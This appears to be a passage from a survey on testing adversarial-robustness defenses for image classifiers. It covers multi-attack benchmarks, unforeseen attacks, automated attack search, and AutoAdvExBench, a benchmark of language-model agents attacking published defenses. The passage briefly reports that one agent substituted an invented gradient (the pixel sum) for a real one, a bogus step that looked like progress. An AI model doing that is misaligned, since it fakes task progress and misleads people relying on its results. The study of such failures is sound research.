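In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides the usual $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, these included color shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic warping, changes to an image's JPEG-compressed form, and changes limited by the LPIPS measure of visual difference.

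A strong attack would lower every model's accuracy, so Dai and colleagues compare each model with a small network, a ResNet-18, adversarially trained on that attack alone. If the ResNet-18 keeps 50% accuracy under the attack and the tested model keeps 30%, the model scores 60. They report each model's average and lowest scores.

The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. Every model therefore had less than 3.3% accuracy against at least one attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing, while a specialist was at least 30 times as accurate against that attack. The worst-case score is the lowest of 180 separate ratios, so it differs from union accuracy, which combines the attacks image by image.

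The scores are low partly because the perturbations ranged up to about 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ and 2.5 in $\ell_2$, roughly three and five times the usual budgets. For each attack, a specialized model resists it better, but a single network might not be able to match all the specialized models at once. The result still refutes any claim that these models resist small changes in general.

Training against one norm didn't always give a lower average score than training against several. A network trained only against $\ell_2$ attacks, with a million synthetic images, had an average score of 65.44. Training against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together gave 63.54 without extra data and 67.76 with it. Two networks trained on LPIPS attacks had the best worst-case scores but among the lowest clean accuracies.

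In separate experiments on LPIPS-trained networks, adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but barely changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score. Dai and colleagues traced this decline to elastic warping, the only attack type whose worst-case score fell during training.

### Attacks unseen in training

An attack is unforeseen if the defense's developers did not use it in training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of six such attacks called ImageNet-UA. This team is different from the one behind the neural-ODE defense. Two of the attacks, $\ell_1$ and elastic warping, adapt earlier methods. Of the other four, one changes an image's JPEG-compressed form, and the rest add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern. The attacker adjusts each attack's parameters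 by gradient steps. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and light snow optimized this way harms the classifier more than heavy random snow.

They adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each time against a particular attack at a particular size. As in MultiRobustBench, a score compares a network's accuracy with that of networks trained for the attack being tested, here over six sizes. The table shows what happened as they trained against larger $\ell_\infty$ changes:

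| Largest $\ell_\infty$ change in training | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ score | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 level | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of up to 4 levels also helped against the other attacks. Going from 4 levels to 16 raised the $\ell_\infty$ score by 17 points but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by almost 5, a drop that testing with only $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have missed.

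Training against $\ell_2$ attacks did better, scoring up to 50.7 against unforeseen attacks. Training against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together took twice the computation and scored only 50.9.

Each attack targeted one random wrong class per picture, so the networks' actual accuracies were probably lower than measured. The effect on the scores is harder to predict, because the specialists were tested with the same attacks. Now that all six attacks are published, developers can train against them. Kang and colleagues ask them not to, but this is hard to enforce on a leaderboard.

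### Are small-norm attacks realistic?

Kang and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, object that real attackers have no reason to stay within a small norm. Advertisers trying to get past an image-based ad blocker can alter their pictures in any way that still sells the product, and they change methods when the blocker improves. Apruzzese and colleagues make a related complaint in the title of their 2022 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients."

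The usual argument for a precise and simple threat model is that it makes a claim refutable, because anyone can check whether an adversarial example counts. If a defense claimed robustness to "realistic" changes, its developers and attackers would argue about which changes count. Attackers were able to refute most of the broken defenses in the literature because the developers had stated a limit on perturbation size.

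This is a good argument for precise limits but not for any particular norm. The fog and elastic attacks also have numerical limits, so a tester can refute a claim about them in the same way. Perturbations with small norms rarely leave the true class in doubt, whereas Kang and colleagues note that their largest distortions can confuse people. Testers can address this by keeping the sizes moderate, without leaving such attacks out.

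Carlini and colleagues also defend small norms by arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, which makes the norm test a minimum requirement. The ImageNet-UA results fit this view. Moderate $\ell_\infty$ training tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, so the norm measures something useful, but beyond that level of training the $\ell_\infty$ score and the unforeseen-attack score moved in opposite directions. A company choosing an image filter for an ad blocker should therefore treat a poor $\ell_\infty$ result as a reason to reject the filter, and should still test a filter with a good result on the changes that advertisers actually make.

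## Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Testing every new defense with an adaptive attack would take far more expert time than is available, so it matters whether the work can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated." They argued that each defense fails for its own reason, so no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. They also argued that finding the reason requires understanding the defense, which they did by studying its paper and code.

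The first premise rules out a fixed attack such as AutoAttack as a complete test, but a program could still choose a different attack for each defense. Defenses are also less varied than the thirteen cases suggest. Tramèr and colleagues avoided picking two that they expected to fail alike, yet some still failed in similar ways. None of the attacks needed a new technique, so much of the expert's work is choosing and combining known ones, and a computer can search through combinations.

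### Searching over attack components

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a search. They took existing adaptive attacks apart and sorted the pieces into three groups:

- **Attack algorithms and their settings.** There are eight algorithms, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, with options such as the number of steps, random restarts and EOT.
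- **Changes to the network.** The program can delete a layer if its input and output have the same size. It can also apply BPDA to a layer, using either the identity function or one of two small networks trained to imitate the layer.
- **Losses.** These include cross-entropy, DLR and logit matching, the loss that defeated The Odds are Odd.

The program uses the changed network only to produce candidate pictures, and then tries them on the real defense. A poor substitute for a layer can therefore waste time but can't produce a false success. The search goes as follows:

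1. Run Auto-PGD with each possible change to the network, and keep the change that works best.
2. Try 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 pictures. A statistical model of the earlier trials suggests which combination to try next.
3. Test the best 16 on 200 pictures, then the best four of those on 400, and keep the winner.
4. Set aside the pictures that the winner breaks, and repeat from step 2 until there are three attacks.

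Narrowing down the combinations in step 3 saves most of the work. Each round takes about 11,200 attack runs, each on one picture, while trying all 64 combinations on 10,000 pictures would take 640,000.

The best substitute for a layer varies by defense, so it is worth trying several. Against thermometer encoding, BPDA reduced accuracy to 18.5% with the identity function and to 3.7% with the larger imitation network. Against JPEG compression, the identity function did slightly better than either imitation network.

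Yao and colleagues compared their search with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. They added BPDA to AutoAttack so it could handle non-differentiable defenses. The table gives six of the results, with times in minutes on one graphics card.

| Defense | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, search | AutoAttack time | Time for the attack found | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 108 | 296 |
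| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, at 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 157 | 100 | 179 |
| The same, with more time per picture | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 |
| Random rotation before a robust network | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 | 462 | 900 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 110 | 56 | 502 |
| Adversarially trained network from RobustBench | 62.80% | 62.79% | 818 | 226 | 761 |

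The paper reports gains of 3.0 to 50.8 points over AutoAttack on ten models. The two largest gains needed more than the default settings. One is the k-Winners-Take-All result in the third row, and the other came from using eight attacks instead of three on the detector by Stutz and colleagues. With the default settings, the gain was at least 3 points on nine models, and the largest was 38.1.

The detector is the best evidence against the 2020 claim. Its developers' own adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 36.9%, or 31.6% with black-box attacks added. The eight-attack search reduced it to 26.87%. The search didn't include the developers' attack among its components, but it found a loss that works in a similar way.

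On the five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the attacks found by the search gave results within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. Yao and colleagues emphasize that these attacks run 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack. But when the time spent searching is included, AutoAttack was faster on all 24 models. The search saves time only if the tester uses the resulting attack repeatedly.

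Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look, because some of the search's components come from the 2020 study. k-Winners-Take-All and Turning a Weakness into a Strength were among the thirteen defenses in that study, so the search already had many of the components that had broken them. Yao and colleagues tried to address this by removing NES, which they considered responsible for the 0.16% result on k-Winners-Take-All. The search still reduced accuracy to 2.31%, but this was an easy test because AutoAttack had already reduced it to 5.40%.

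Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their search space is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack. The search is impractical for diffusion purifiers because it normally allows an attack at most 3 seconds per image, whereas Kassis and colleagues needed about 17 seconds for a single step on DiffPure. They also had to fix the code that computed the gradients, which can't be done by choosing a different loss or algorithm.

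The search might not break DUCAT, the defense with dummy classes, because breaking it took a loss that treats two outputs as one class, and the search has no such loss. Logit matching might still work, because if a picture of a deer has the same logits as a photograph of a truck, the defense will classify it as a truck, whether or not the attacker knows about the dummy classes.

### Adapting the starting points and the effort

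*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that automates much less than Yao and colleagues' Adaptive AutoAttack, despite the similar name. It always runs PGD with a margin loss, and adapts only where the attack starts and which images get more steps for each network.

Before each run of PGD, the attack changes the image to raise a weighted sum of the logits. With a weight of −0.5 on the correct class and 0.8 on another, for instance, this change tends to lower the correct class's logit and raise the other. The attack uses random weights in the first round, and in later rounds it favors weights with the same signs as those that succeeded. On the 11 networks that Liu and colleagues examined, the successful weights had a bias that differed across networks.

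The attack also drops difficult pictures and runs more steps on the rest. After the first round, it ranks the remaining pictures by loss and drops the hardest 10%, then 20% in the next round, and eventually 97%. A dropped picture counts as correctly classified, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

This attack gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, by about 0.1 points on average and 0.46 at most. It needed about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. But nearly all of these models were trained with variants of adversarial training, on which AutoAttack was already close to the best known result. The reduction in passes was smaller where the original evaluations had been badly wrong. On Feature Scattering, for example, the attack needed 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

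This makes a standard test need less computation, but it is barely relevant to the 2020 claim, because the attack can't replace a filter's gradient or account for a detector, however good its starting points are.

### Agents that read the code

Neither program can read a paper or work out what a defense is meant to do. A language-model agent can at least try. It is a language model that can open files, run code and use the results to decide what to do next. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents can do the whole job of breaking a defense. Carlini and Tramèr worked on this benchmark and had also made the 2020 claim.

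They started with 612,495 papers, almost everything posted on the preprint server arXiv in ten years. A simple text classifier narrowed these to just over 10,000, and GPT-4o narrowed those to 1,652. They then selected 211 papers by hand that proposed a defense, had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, often because it relied on outdated libraries. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contains published defenses rewritten to be as easy to analyze as possible.

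An agent can receive the paper, the code, a working function that runs the defense, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return 1,000 altered images within the budget, and it may use any method and any amount of computation. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting each defense's accuracy under attack. For a single number, they count the defenses whose accuracy under attack is less than half their clean accuracy, and the table uses this count. Its first two rows are from the March 2025 preprint, and the other two are from the conference version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published in July.

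| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate because the preprint gives both 6 and 9 of 51 for the same agent. With only 24 exercises, the difference between 75% and 54% could be partly luck, but the gap between exercises and real defenses is much too large to be luck.

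Even a perfect attacker couldn't reach 100% on the real defenses, because they include TRADES and three other methods based on adversarial training. In Liu and colleagues' tests, networks trained with these four methods kept 53% to 60% accuracy under attack, which is more than half their clean accuracy (42% to 44%). An agent could therefore match the strongest attack on such a network and still get no credit.

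### Where the agents got stuck

Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the code. In an exercise, the weakness is easy to see, whereas in a real project it may be buried in a thousand lines that have nothing to do with it. Their agent worked through four tasks in order, and its progress on the 51 real defenses shows where it failed:

| Task completed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
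| Run the defense on a picture and get class probabilities | 15 | 31 |
| Make this computation differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| Carry out a useful FGSM attack | 8 | 13 |
| Carry out a successful PGD attack | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defenses. For 20 of these, it never produced a usable version of the defense. Many defenses alter the image in ordinary Python code that is hard to make differentiable. With some randomized defenses, the agent had a correct version but didn't recognize that it was correct, because the outputs changed from run to run.

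No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would be 11 of 35, or 31%.

These are programming problems, and they are weak evidence of whether a program can find out why a defense fails. The other 20 failures are closer to the second premise of the 2020 claim. In nine cases the agent couldn't make the defense differentiable, and in nine more it had gradients that were useless for an attack. One agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the image's pixel values, which is nonzero but unrelated to the defense. When a defense had masked gradients at the last stage, the agent never found the right fix.

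The benchmark includes six of the thirteen defenses from the 2020 study, which allows a rough comparison between agents and experts. In March 2025, at least one agent broke k-Winners-Take-All and Mixup Inference. None broke EMPIR, the error-correcting ensemble, the training loss with class centers or Turning a Weakness into a Strength. The error-correcting ensemble kept 62.9% accuracy against the best agent, but less than 5% against the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. Some of the agents' failures may also have been programming problems.

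Giving the agent the defense's paper didn't improve its results and sometimes made them worse. Even a paper describing a successful attack made no significant difference. Carlini and colleagues think the agents got stuck too early for this knowledge to be useful. The order of the four tasks, which people had supplied, mattered more. Without that order, and with up to 30 rounds of debugging, each of three models broke between one and three defenses.

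### Newer models and first breaks

All these scores come from models available by mid-2025. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still lists the gap between exercises and real code as an open problem, but it relies on the March 2025 scores rather than new measurements.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing attacks on language models, but did much worse without a library of earlier methods. The search by Yao and colleagues also depended on what experts had already invented.

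The benchmark doesn't show that an AI system was the first to break a published defense. Experts had already broken several of the 51 defenses, and the models may have seen those attacks in training. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, so a successful attack doesn't definitively break the original defense. They cite Carlini's 2023 attack on a defense called AI-Guardian as an earlier case in which a language model assisted a human expert.

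### What a failed agent would tell us

Automated attacks would be useful well before they matched experts. In the March 2025 tests, language-model fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, or at most about $280 for all 75. At that price, a conference could test every submitted defense, and leaderboard maintainers could retest old entries whenever a better model came out, without waiting for volunteers. Anyone can check the adversarial examples the agent returns, so nobody would have to trust its reasoning.

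A failed attack is much harder to interpret. If 90 of 100 new defenses are weak and an agent breaks 37% of the weak ones, about 33, then 57 of the 67 unbroken defenses are still weak. A failed attack therefore lowers the chance that a defense is weak only from 90% to 85%. If the agent broke 90% of the weak defenses, a failed attack would lower that chance to 47%. These figures are invented, and they assume that nobody tuned a defense against the agent, as developers can already do with AutoAttack.

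A failure is more informative if the tester can see how far the agent got. The website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* provides logs of the benchmark runs, sorted by defense and model. If a log shows that the agent never got the defense to run, the failure is no evidence about robustness either way. If the agent produced an attack that runs, the tester can apply the planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues to it before counting its failure as evidence of robustness.
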